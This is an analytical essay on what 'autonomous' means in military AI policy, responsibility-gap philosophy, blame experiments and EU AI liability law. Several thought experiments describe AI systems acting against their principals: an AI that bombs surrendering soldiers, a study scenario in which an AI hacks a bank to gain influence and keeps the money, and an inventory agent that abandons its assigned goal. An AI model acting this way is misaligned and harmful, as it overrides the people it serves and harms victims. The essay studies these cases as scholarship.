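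CSIS argues that the directive should cover any agent that can select and engage targets without an operator, whether it sits inside a munition or directs many of them, because software now combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and "decides when and what to strike". This broader definition keeps to the operational sense of "autonomous" and follows from it. If the test is who selects the target, it doesn't matter whether the selection happens in the drone or in a command center. But CSIS goes too far in adding that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". That would include software that schedules fuel deliveries to an airbase, which selects no targets.

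### "Fully autonomous weapons" in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercive action against a prominent American technology firm. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

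The glossary of Directive 3000.09 has no entry for "fully autonomous". A clause that used the phrase could exclude only weapons that work without a supervisor, or it could exclude every weapon that picks its own targets, including a ship's supervised defense against incoming missiles. Someone could support either limit without thinking that Claude might choose its own wars, because a model that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier is dangerous even when it is trying to do exactly what its user wants.

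The two sides were also arguing about authority, in Ferreira's sense of who can withdraw a task. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, settles that question for government systems. It directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on or prevent its use. Under this rule, officials and commanders, rather than the vendor, would keep full control of the system.

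The memorandum also distinguishes two properties that the directive's definitions don't. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A drone is controllable, for example, if its supervisor can see that it has picked the wrong truck and call it off. *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". It comes much closer to the question of whose ends the system serves, because it concerns whether the system pursues the objectives people gave it. The memorandum doesn't suggest that present systems have ends of their own, but it treats their objectives as something developers have to get right, and it requires agencies to ensure both properties.

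It ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. As of early December 2026 there is no public report of a new edition, so the 2023 definitions still appear to be in force, though the Pentagon could have revised the directive without announcing it.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, and would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also bar the use of autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The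 record-keeping requirement is probably the most useful for the disputes described above, because such records from Libya might have shown whether the Kargu-2 or an operator picked the targets.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added a new use of the word "autonomous" on September 30, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Despite the headline, the command doesn't exist yet and needs legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets October 1, 2027, as the date for initial operations. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7.

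The memo defines the command's mission as leading the department "in autonomous warfare" by building cheap "unmanned capabilities" at scale. "Autonomous" there means little more than "without a crew on board", and many such machines are far from autonomous in the directive's sense. CSIS reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, takes three to six people, including a commander who decides to attack. If the new command buys thousands of these drones, newspapers could report a vast autonomous arsenal, and a count of autonomous weapons based on the command's budget would include them, even though people would still choose every target.

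International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps, have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but in November a conference of the members extended the talks to 2028.

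Some of the delay comes from conflicting interests, since states that expect to gain from these weapons have little reason to give them up, and a better definition wouldn't change that. But the choice of definition will determine how much any agreement restricts. A ban using the Red Cross's definition would cover the Harpy, while one using China's five features would cover none of the four weapons in the table, so every state in the negotiations could sign it and keep them.

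## Responsibility, blame and the decision to kill

Governments argue over definitions of autonomous weapons partly because they disagree about whether such weapons are wrong. One influential objection is that nobody could fairly be blamed for what the weapons do, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*. Some versions of the objection concern machines that people can't predict, and others concern machines that choose their own ends. Campaigners have sometimes used the second kind against weapons that merely pick targets without an operator.

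### The robot that bombed surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI hasn't misidentified them or misunderstood its orders. It has reasons for the attack, but none that could justify it, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to put on trial. His argument runs as follows:

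1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone fairly responsible for the deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.
3. The officer who sent the weapon into battle is not responsible either.
4. Nor is the machine, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends premise 1 as the minimum respect we owe our enemies. If nobody answers for the decision to kill them, he writes, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives also deserve to know who was responsible and why, and courts can't try war crimes if they can't identify a responsible person. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody at fault, so the premise rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

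Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it accepts the risk. And a system that learns from experience may do things that its programmers could "neither control nor predict". He compares the programmers to parents whose children have grown up and left home.

The officer is the more obvious candidate, since artillery commanders already answer for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thinks orders only influence a truly autonomous weapon and don't determine what it does, so at some point the officer would be punished for the weapon's decision.

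Sparrow argues that we could punish a machine only if we could make it suffer, and in a way that would leave us feeling remorse if it turned out to be innocent. Docking its wages or giving it electric shocks would not count unless it suffered in that sense. But a machine that did would be a moral person, so using it in place of human soldiers would still mean sending moral persons to die.

Sparrow finds the closest parallel in child soldiers. A child is independent enough that the commander doesn't fully control what happens, but too immature to bear the blame. He expects sophisticated weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

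### What the weapon would have to be like

Sparrow notes that "autonomous" often means only that a weapon can act "independently of immediate human control", and says that such weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. In his stronger sense, which is self-direction, an agent's actions come from its own ends, and a fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen those ends. His principle that nobody else can be responsible for an autonomous agent's actions uses this stronger sense.

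His three reasons for excusing people and machines depend on different properties, as the radar-hunting Harpy shows.

| Candidate | Sparrow's reason for excusing it | Property the weapon needs | Does the reason apply to the Harpy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programmer** | Could not control or predict the outcome | It learns and changes after its makers release it | No, because the Harpy doesn't learn |
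| **Commander** | Orders did not determine the attack | It has ends of its own | No, because a person chose to attack radars |
| **Machine** | Cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it | It is not a moral person | Yes |

Sparrow can't excuse the commander on the grounds that the weapon is unpredictable, because he has already conceded the artillery case. He also points out that armies want smart weapons because they hit the intended target more reliably. If autonomy were just unpredictability, a more autonomous weapon would be a worse one. So the commander's excuse has to be that the weapon has ends of its own.

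The weak point in Sparrow's argument is the phrase "choose their own targets". Sparrow says this ability distinguishes autonomous weapons from existing ones, and that if machines are "really" choosing their own targets, the commander is not responsible for the deaths. But in the Pentagon's sense, a Harpy also selects its own target. Substituting that sense turns the claim into "if a weapon identifies individual targets without an operator, its commander is not responsible for the deaths". That doesn't follow, since the commander ordered the Harpy to destroy radars in a particular valley. The claim holds only for a weapon that could decide against what its commander wanted.

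The reasons Sparrow suggests for the bombing also differ in whether they serve the commander's end or the machine's own. The AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or may have wanted to frighten other enemy troops. In either case it chose a criminal means to its commander's goal of winning, and an officer who gave such a machine so vague a goal deserves a lot of blame. Sparrow also suggests that the machine may have wanted revenge for the robots it had fought alongside. Revenge would be an end of its own, and this reason fits his argument best.

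Sparrow himself doesn't confuse the two meanings, because he concludes that existing weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The problem arises when others apply his objection to weapons that lack ends of their own. Human Rights Watch drew on his objection in its 2012 case against killer robots, although it defined the weapons much as the Pentagon does. Waser (2013) complained that neither that publication nor the Pentagon's directive distinguished "operational" autonomy from a volitional kind that involves intentions or goals. A campaigner who uses the operational definition needs an argument that works for predictable machines that only pursue other people's goals, or at least for unpredictable ones.

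### The elevator that left an executive waiting

Matthias had already made an argument of that kind in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where he coined the term for machines that learn. Most of his examples are civilian. In one, the elevators in a tall office building learn traffic patterns by trial and error. One of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the software had changed its own settings since installation.

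Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. A candle's owner is responsible if it sets the house on fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. No manual can describe what a machine will do if it keeps learning. Its designers must allow it to make mistakes, since it learns by trying things out.

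The argument doesn't require the elevator to want anything. Matthias sets aside whether such systems are really intelligent, because the gap is on the human side. So his use of "autonomous" passes the substitution test, and the dispute is over whether people need to predict a particular event to be responsible for it.

Matthias thinks they do. If 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, he says, that figure doesn't help to assign responsibility because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But we often hold people responsible for risks when they know only the rate. A brewery can't predict which bottle will burst, but it is still responsible for the one that does. Matthias's point is stronger for systems that continue to learn after release, because a failure rate measured in March may no longer be correct in June.

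### Bridges, malaria pills and acceptable failure

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, criticize Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and forced them to fight. Simpson and Müller think it obvious that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children committed. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who lacks the competence to use it, just as it is to let a learner drive alone. In their view, an officer who sends out a nearly autonomous robot is responsible in the same way.

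This is a good answer when the officer should have known better. But suppose extensive tests show that a weapon attacks surrendering soldiers less often than human crews do. An officer who relies on those tests isn't negligent, even though the weapon may still bomb prisoners one day.

For cases like this they use the idea of a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability that law or morality requires of a product. If a bridge collapses and kills people because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if the cause is rainfall expected once in 300 years, and a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere, the deaths may be nobody's fault.

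They also separate responsibility from blame. Suppose regulators decide that an antimalarial drug may cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, and the drug meets that standard. The company that sells it is responsible for the hallucinations it causes and may owe compensation, but has done nothing blameworthy. Similarly, regulators would set a standard for weapons, engineers would have to build to it, and officers would have to use the weapons within their limits. Some civilians might still die without anyone being to blame.

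Simpson and Müller accept this smaller gap, and suggest that it differs from Sparrow's because of a system's ability "to decide on its own ends". Without that ability, a machine can't revise the ends its programmers set. They add that their argument doesn't depend on this suggestion, but it affects how far the argument extends. Tests can establish a failure rate for a machine that keeps pursuing the same goal. They would be much less informative about a weapon that could reconsider what it was fighting for, and an officer who sent one into battle would probably be reckless.

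Another objection is that robots protect one side's soldiers by moving risk onto the other side's civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing policies for a population of 20 million, an example they adapt from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **No intervention** | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
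| **E** | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| **F** | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| **G** | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that replacing soldiers with robots is like G if the robots kill fewer civilians than an all-human army would. They therefore require that the risk to civilians be lower than with human soldiers and as low as the technology allows. They report that experts disagree about whether robots will meet the first requirement. They expect robots to meet it most easily in the air, at sea and in space, where there are few civilians, and against armored vehicles, which have distinctive shapes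 and heat signatures.

How well this answers Sparrow depends on what "responsible" means in his premise 1. Regulated weapons can satisfy the premise if it means that someone must answer for a death and compensate the family, but not if it means that there must be someone to punish for every wrongful death. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter, argues that a responsibility gap isn't necessarily a problem.

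### Assigning responsibility in advance

Others try to fill the responsibility gap by agreement or institutional rules. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that an office-holder could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, in exchange for the prestige of the office. This weakens Sparrow's objection that blaming the officer is unfair, since the officer has volunteered. But a victim's relatives might not accept the volunteer as the killer. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks instead to the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among many people.

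Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that existing legal doctrines can attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people or companies. For example, the long-established doctrine of *respondeat superior* makes employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. Employers are liable under this doctrine even though employees have ends of their own, which counts against Sparrow's principle that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. However, the doctrine mostly determines who pays damages, while Sparrow was asking who should be tried for a war crime.

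Other writers defend punishing the machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* responds to what it calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Punishing a robot might serve a purpose, perhaps by expressing condemnation, even if the robot can't feel anything. Sparrow could reply that this would satisfy our wish for revenge without being punishment.

### A death that no person considered

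The dignity argument concerns the person killed rather than the person who might be blamed. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), Christof Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council that robots should not have the power of life and death over human beings. His reason, quoted in JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013), was that machines "lack morality and mortality". He asked for a moratorium, not the ban reported in the headline. The philosopher Peter Asaro had argued in 2012 that nobody may leave lethal force to an automated process unless a person judges its use legitimate in each case.

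Heyns uses "autonomous" in the operational sense. He defines the weapons as the Pentagon does and says the word doesn't imply anything like free will or moral agency. He expects humans to program the machines' "ultimate goals" and the machines to turn those goals into tasks. His argument passes the substitution test, as the warning from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots does, because people can choose every goal a weapon serves without anyone considering whether a particular man should die. Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and respect* (2016), where he too described the robots as destroying targets without an operator's direct oversight.

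The argument may also cover some weapons that have a supervisor. Heyns warns that a machine can reach a decision in nanoseconds, using information its supervisor can't easily check, so the power to override it may mean little in practice. Sparrow had expected similar pressures to weaken any rule that a human must approve each shot. He argued that battles were getting faster, enemies would jam the radio links, and an army that waited for approval would lose to one that didn't.

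One difficulty for the dignity argument is that older weapons also kill people whom nobody considered individually. An artillery crew that shells a trench usually knows nothing about the men in it. If dignity requires a judgment about each victim, it rules out most artillery fire. If it requires only a judgment about a place and a kind of target, a commander who sends a loitering weapon into one valley for two hours to hunt radars has met the requirement. Defenders of the argument therefore have to say at what level a person must decide, from the war aim down to the individual shot. They have a stronger case against weapons that select human beings by a sensor profile than against weapons that select radars.

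Simpson and Müller add that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on convention. People once considered artillery an unchivalrous way to kill but now accept it, and shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. Robots may likewise become ordinary. This prediction about attitudes is plausible, but people have also become used to practices that really were degrading, so familiarity alone can't settle whether killing by robots is degrading.

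### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a different objection in 2015. As *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* summarizes it, they hold that moral reasoning can't be reduced to rules that a programmer could write down, and that autonomous weapons can't act for moral reasons at all, and so can't act for the right ones. They compare these weapons to human soldiers who act correctly but whose motives disturb us. A racist soldier might enlist because he wants to kill members of another ethnic group. Even if he obeys the laws of war and shoots only legitimate targets, most of us would not want him in the army. A sociopath who feels nothing about killing is troubling for a related reason.

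Purves and his co-authors have in mind weapons that are nearly the opposite of Sparrow's vengeful robot. These systems are very good at a narrow task, and the co-authors reject Sparrow's assumption that they will have anything like desires, beliefs and values. Their objection depends on machines lacking moral agency, so someone who defended the weapons by saying that they aren't "truly autonomous", because they have no will of their own, would be conceding much of its premise.

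It is less clear why the machine's reasons should matter. A bullet doesn't act for the right reasons either, and we judge the person who fired it. The argument works only if the weapon takes over a decision that a soldier would otherwise make. Purves and his co-authors accept that a "smart" landmine that could tell soldiers from children would face an objection that an ordinary mine escapes, because only the smart mine would choose whom to kill. This is awkward, because an ordinary mine also kills without any moral reason and is worse at telling people apart.

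They say other considerations could outweigh the objection if the machines made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than human soldiers. They also note that, in the landmine case, sparing civilians would be a real moral improvement. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

### Whom people blame when an AI robs a bank

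Philosophers ask whom it would be *fair* to blame. Psychologists can measure whom people do blame. The researchers who varied the "self-directedness" of AI systems across scenarios in 2026 told participants about an AI that hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. The user, Henry Brown, wants money for a political campaign. The scenarios differ in how much he decides:

- **The human sets the goal and the means.** Brown tells the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at the bank.
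- **The human sets only the goal.** Brown tells it to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank.
- **The AI sets both.** Brown only mentions his political ambitions. The AI concludes that money would increase its influence, which it has come to value, and it hacks the bank and keeps the proceeds in accounts it controls.

Each participant read one scenario and rated how far Brown and the AI had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved. The table shows the average ratings out of 100.

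| | Human sets goal and means | Human sets only the goal | AI sets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brown: cause** | 82 | 51 | 48 |
| **AI: cause** | 62 | 80 | 78 |
| **Brown: blame** | 87 | 50 | 49 |
| **AI: blame** | 47 | 74 | 73 |

Ratings changed sharply when the AI chose the means but hardly changed further when it also chose the goal. None of the differences between the last two scenarios was statistically significant. With only about 55 people per scenario, the experiment could have missed a real difference of about ten points, but not one as large as the first change.

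Participants' answers don't show that the public is indifferent to whether an AI has ends of its own, because Brown also changes between the first two scenarios, from a man who orders a crime to one who makes a careless request. Participants may have been responding to his intentions more than to the AI's independence. The third scenario isn't a clear case of self-direction either. The AI has a goal that nobody assigned, but the story doesn't show that it could reconsider its desire for influence, and Bostrom's paper clip machine couldn't reconsider its goal.

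In another experiment with the roles swapped, the AI wanted money for its own campaign and Brown did the hacking. When the AI ordered him to break into the bank, participants still blamed him more, by 87 to 57. So under explicit instructions, people held the human more responsible whether he gave the order or carried it out. When the AI told him only to make money quickly and he thought of hacking, he received 94 for blame and the AI 26. The AI had received only 74 when hacking was its own idea.

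The researchers recruited 160 people for the role swap, but some of their statistical tests imply 168. The ratings given here come from tables that match 160, and the alternative averages differ by only about two points. The finding that people judge humans more harshly than machines may not generalize. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, and that this effect was the same for humans and machines.

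The researchers also added a developer who had released the AI without adequate security tests. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes of the losses. Brown's causal rating fell to 38, from 51 in the earlier version without the developer. The researchers conclude that this runs counter to the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible even when an AI plays the main part.

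This finding is some evidence against the expectation that juries or voters will let companies off because "the AI did it". But it doesn't refute Sparrow or Matthias, who argued that blaming someone would be unfair, not that people wouldn't do it. An officer whom everyone blames may still have had no control over what happened. The participants, from Britain and the United States, were judging an invented bank robbery, so their answers may not carry over to killings in war.

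In a final experiment, the researchers retold the story in which Brown only asks for money, but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Brown's rating for cause fell from 51 to 25, and his rating for blame from 50 to 28, although he had made the same request.

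## Autonomy in AI law and claims to legal personality

In law, the word "autonomous" can affect which software a statute covers and who pays when a machine causes damage. The European Union has used the word for both purposes. Its main AI statute uses it in an operational sense and treats goals separately. A 2017 European Parliament resolution started from a similar definition but also raised the question of whether some robots should become legal persons.

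### "Varying levels of autonomy"

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". According to Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, operating with varying levels of autonomy means having "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

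The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which the Commission approved in February and formally adopted in July, require very little autonomy. The autonomy condition in the EU's AI Act excludes only systems that work solely under full manual control. A system can meet the condition even if a person has to enter every input, as long as it generates the output by itself and nobody specifies that output exactly. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

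By this standard, versions A and B of the stock-keeping agent are both autonomous. Version A can't buy anything without the manager's signature, but nobody dictates its draft orders. The Act therefore requires less than operational independence, because a system can count as autonomous even if a person approves every output before anyone uses it. The Act's list of outputs does distinguish A from B. The Commission explains that a recommendation becomes a decision when it takes effect automatically, so A's draft orders are recommendations and B's orders are decisions.

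Most of the software that the guidelines exclude fails a different condition, the ability to infer:

| Software | AI system? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary spreadsheet** | No | It follows fixed rules that people wrote |
| **Chess program with a classical search method** | No | It applies predefined rules and doesn't learn from data |
| **Store forecast that predicts average past sales** | No | A basic statistical rule can match its performance |
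| **Spam filter trained on labeled emails** | Yes | It learned from data how to sort messages |
| **Early expert system for medical diagnosis** | Yes | It draws conclusions from knowledge that doctors supplied |

The chess program chooses every move without a person's help, so it is at least as independent as the spam filter. It is therefore a mistake to read "not an AI system" as "not autonomous". The guidelines make this mistake easier by describing some excluded systems as having little capacity to "adjust autonomously their output". Here "autonomously" refers to how far a system can change its own behavior, which the Act covers separately under adaptiveness.

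### Objectives as a separate element

The Commission divides the definition into seven elements. Autonomy is the second and objectives are the fourth, so the Act separates how a system operates from what it aims at. Explicit objectives are goals that a developer encodes directly, such as a cost function to minimize. Implicit objectives are goals that people can deduce from a system's behavior or assumptions, which may arise from its training data or its interaction with its environment.

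An implicit objective can be one that nobody intended. A news app that learns from clicks, for example, might end up favoring headlines that make readers angry. No engineer wrote that goal, but the app didn't choose it either, and it can't evaluate whether the goal is worth pursuing. The Act covers such an app without implying that it is self-directed. It would also cover a machine that could revise its ends, if the machine met the other conditions, but the definition doesn't require that ability.

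The wording comes largely from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", but a 2023 revision dropped "human-defined" and added a reference to explicit and implicit objectives. The OECD's *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (2024) describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated autonomy to it. It adds that a system's objectives, even implicit ones, can always be traced back to a human who began the system's development. That human may not have wanted the objective, however. The engineers of the news app started the process that led to angry headlines, but they might be dismayed by the result.

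The Commission treats some degree of autonomy as a condition that every AI system must meet, while the OECD's definition mentions autonomy in a separate sentence, as something that varies from one system to another.

In February 2026 the OECD returned to the subject with *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a survey of definitions. An accompanying blog post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that act with "a degree of autonomy" to achieve specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives "autonomously over extended periods" with little supervision. "Autonomously" describes how the agents pursue the objectives, and the post doesn't suggest that the agents choose their own.

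Academic definitions are less careful on this point. *Defining AI Agents* treats autonomy and goal-directed behavior as separate dimensions, but goal-directed behavior includes both forming objectives and achieving them. A system that invents its own projects and one that only completes assigned tasks could therefore both score well on that dimension.

Organizations that use agents also use "autonomy" in the operational sense when they talk about limiting it. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 organizations, none of which said it had deployed agents with unrestricted autonomy. The Korean summary *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026) reports that the organizations commonly fixed the scope of an agent's work and required a person to approve irreversible actions, such as payments. The researchers had contacted 74 organizations, and those with the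 loosest controls may have been less willing to talk.

### The proposal for electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on who pays when robots cause damage. The resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), listed several options to study, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The last was a specific legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

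1. A robot's autonomy is its ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence".
2. The more autonomous a robot is, the less people can regard it as a simple tool in the hands of its maker, owner or user.
3. If a robot can take autonomous decisions, the traditional rules can't identify who should pay for the damage.
4. So the law may need a new category for such robots, with its own rules.

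The Parliament added that this autonomy is "purely technological" and that its degree depends on how designers build the robot to interact with its surroundings. It didn't say that robots have purposes of their own. Its definition is hard to apply as written. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post by a legal scholar who attended a seminar on the proposal, asks how a robot could be free of external influence if somebody had to build it. It also asks how anyone would know that a computer is "taking decisions", since even the Game of Life, a program that updates a grid of cells by a few simple rules, arguably does so.

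The substitution test shows that steps 2 and 3 need different kinds of autonomy. If "autonomous" means acting without a person controlling each action, step 2 is doubtful, because version B works unsupervised and is still the company's tool for filling shelves. Step 2 is more plausible for version C, which has dropped the company's purpose. So the step from independence to a new legal nature is easier to accept if the reader thinks of a self-directed robot, which the Parliament's definition doesn't describe.

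Step 3 depends on whether anyone could have foreseen the damage. The Parliament worried that robots would learn from their own experience in unforeseeable ways, much as Matthias had argued about the elevators. This is a problem for rules that make people pay only for harm they could have foreseen and avoided. But the Parliament also noted in its resolution that the law could hold manufacturers, owners or users *strictly liable*, meaning that they pay even if nobody proves fault. If version B's orders bankrupt a supplier, the supplier knows whose agent placed them. The Parliament also concluded that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human, and that a robot's trainer should bear more of it as the robot's autonomy increases.

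### The open letter and the company analogy

In 2018 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics wrote to the Commission to oppose the idea. Their letter had more than 150 signatories in April (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*) and 257 by June 8 (RENFORCE post). The signatories rejected the claim that liability would be impossible to prove, which they blamed on an overestimate of what robots can do and a picture of them distorted by science fiction.

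The text in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* also argues that no existing model of legal status fits a robot. If the law treated it like a human being, it would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity or pay. If the law treated it like a company, it would need people behind it to represent and direct it, and the signatories said a robot has none. A trust would also need a human trustee in the end.

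The argument about human rights works only against a legal status modelled on that of humans. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the argument was circular. He agreed that current robots have no moral standing, but objected that the letter ruled out rights for any future robot that might deserve them. Whether a robot deserves rights does depend on what it is like, and self-direction might matter there, but the Parliament was asking about compensation.

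The comparison with companies is the proposal's best defense. The Future of Life Institute traces modern corporate personhood to the Dutch East India Company, which in 1602 gained the ability to own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Some legal systems have since recognized rivers and lagoons as persons. Legal personality therefore doesn't require self-direction, since nobody had to show that the company or a river could reconsider its purposes. Nor does a being's independence automatically bring legal responsibility. The robot ethicist Kate Darling pointed out to Gizmodo that a cat makes autonomous decisions and that nobody holds it legally responsible.

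On this defense, electronic personality would be a way to set aside money for claims against a machine. Suppose the law made version B an electronic person with a fund of 50,000 dollars, and a faulty sales feed led it to order 80,000 dollars' worth of hoses that nobody wanted. The supplier could claim the 50,000 without proving who caused the fault. But if the new status shielded the company that owns B from liability, the supplier would lose the other 30,000. Darling objected that the proposal gives manufacturers the wrong incentives. The example supports this, because a firm could put a small fund behind a risky machine and leave its victims with the rest of the loss.

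The signatories' point about representation is less of an obstacle, since the law could name the owner as the person who appears in court for B. The defense does show that the proposal needs no robot with a will. But it also removes the reason for limiting the status to autonomous robots, because a lawmaker could attach a fund to a crane in the same way. Autonomy would then serve only as a rough guide to which machines cause damage that is hard to trace.

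### The Parliament changes its mind

On October 20, 2020, the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for a different approach. Its new resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), concluded that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality. It observed that the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It might be impossible to trace a particular harm to a particular human decision, but the law could still make the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable.

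The draft regulation attached to the resolution also redefined "autonomous". Under the new definition, an autonomous system interprets input and uses pre-determined instructions without being limited to them, but its behavior remains "targeted at, fulfilling the goal it was given". This describes operational independence in pursuit of an assigned goal, whereas the 2017 definition had not mentioned goals.

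Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, up to two million euros for death or injury and one million for damage to property. Other operators could escape liability by proving they were not at fault, for example by showing that they chose a suitable system, monitored it and installed updates. Neither group could argue in its defence that the harm came from an autonomous activity of the system.

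Because of the new definition, that last rule might not literally have covered version C, whose behavior no longer serves the goal it was given. An operator could have argued that C's bird project was not "autonomous" in the regulation's sense. This would probably not have helped much, since the basic rules applied to any harm an AI system caused, whatever goal it was pursuing. This is an advantage of basing liability on who controls a risk instead of on a theory of what the machine is.

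The draft was a request to the Commission and never became law in that form. In *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, Pizzetti writes that the EU now treats even the most advanced AI systems as products, though he thinks the question of their legal personality remains open.

### Inventions and a picture with no human author

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has repeatedly gone to court over work he says his AI systems produced autonomously. He says his system DABUS devised a food container and a flashing emergency light without a human inventor, and he applied for patents in many countries with DABUS named as the inventor. Another of his systems, the "Creativity Machine", produced a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He asked the US Copyright Office to register it with the machine as author, and described it as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm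 running on a machine".

In both sets of cases, "autonomously" mainly meant that no person had made the inventive or creative contribution, which could be true of a system that had never chosen an end. Thaler has expanded the name DABUS as "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", but his legal argument didn't depend on sentience. He argued that a machine can be an inventor or author, and that its owner should hold the rights.

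The courts mostly ruled without deciding how autonomous the machines were. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", meaning a human being. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (2023). It said it was not deciding whether the law ought to protect inventions that machines make autonomously, and remarked that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

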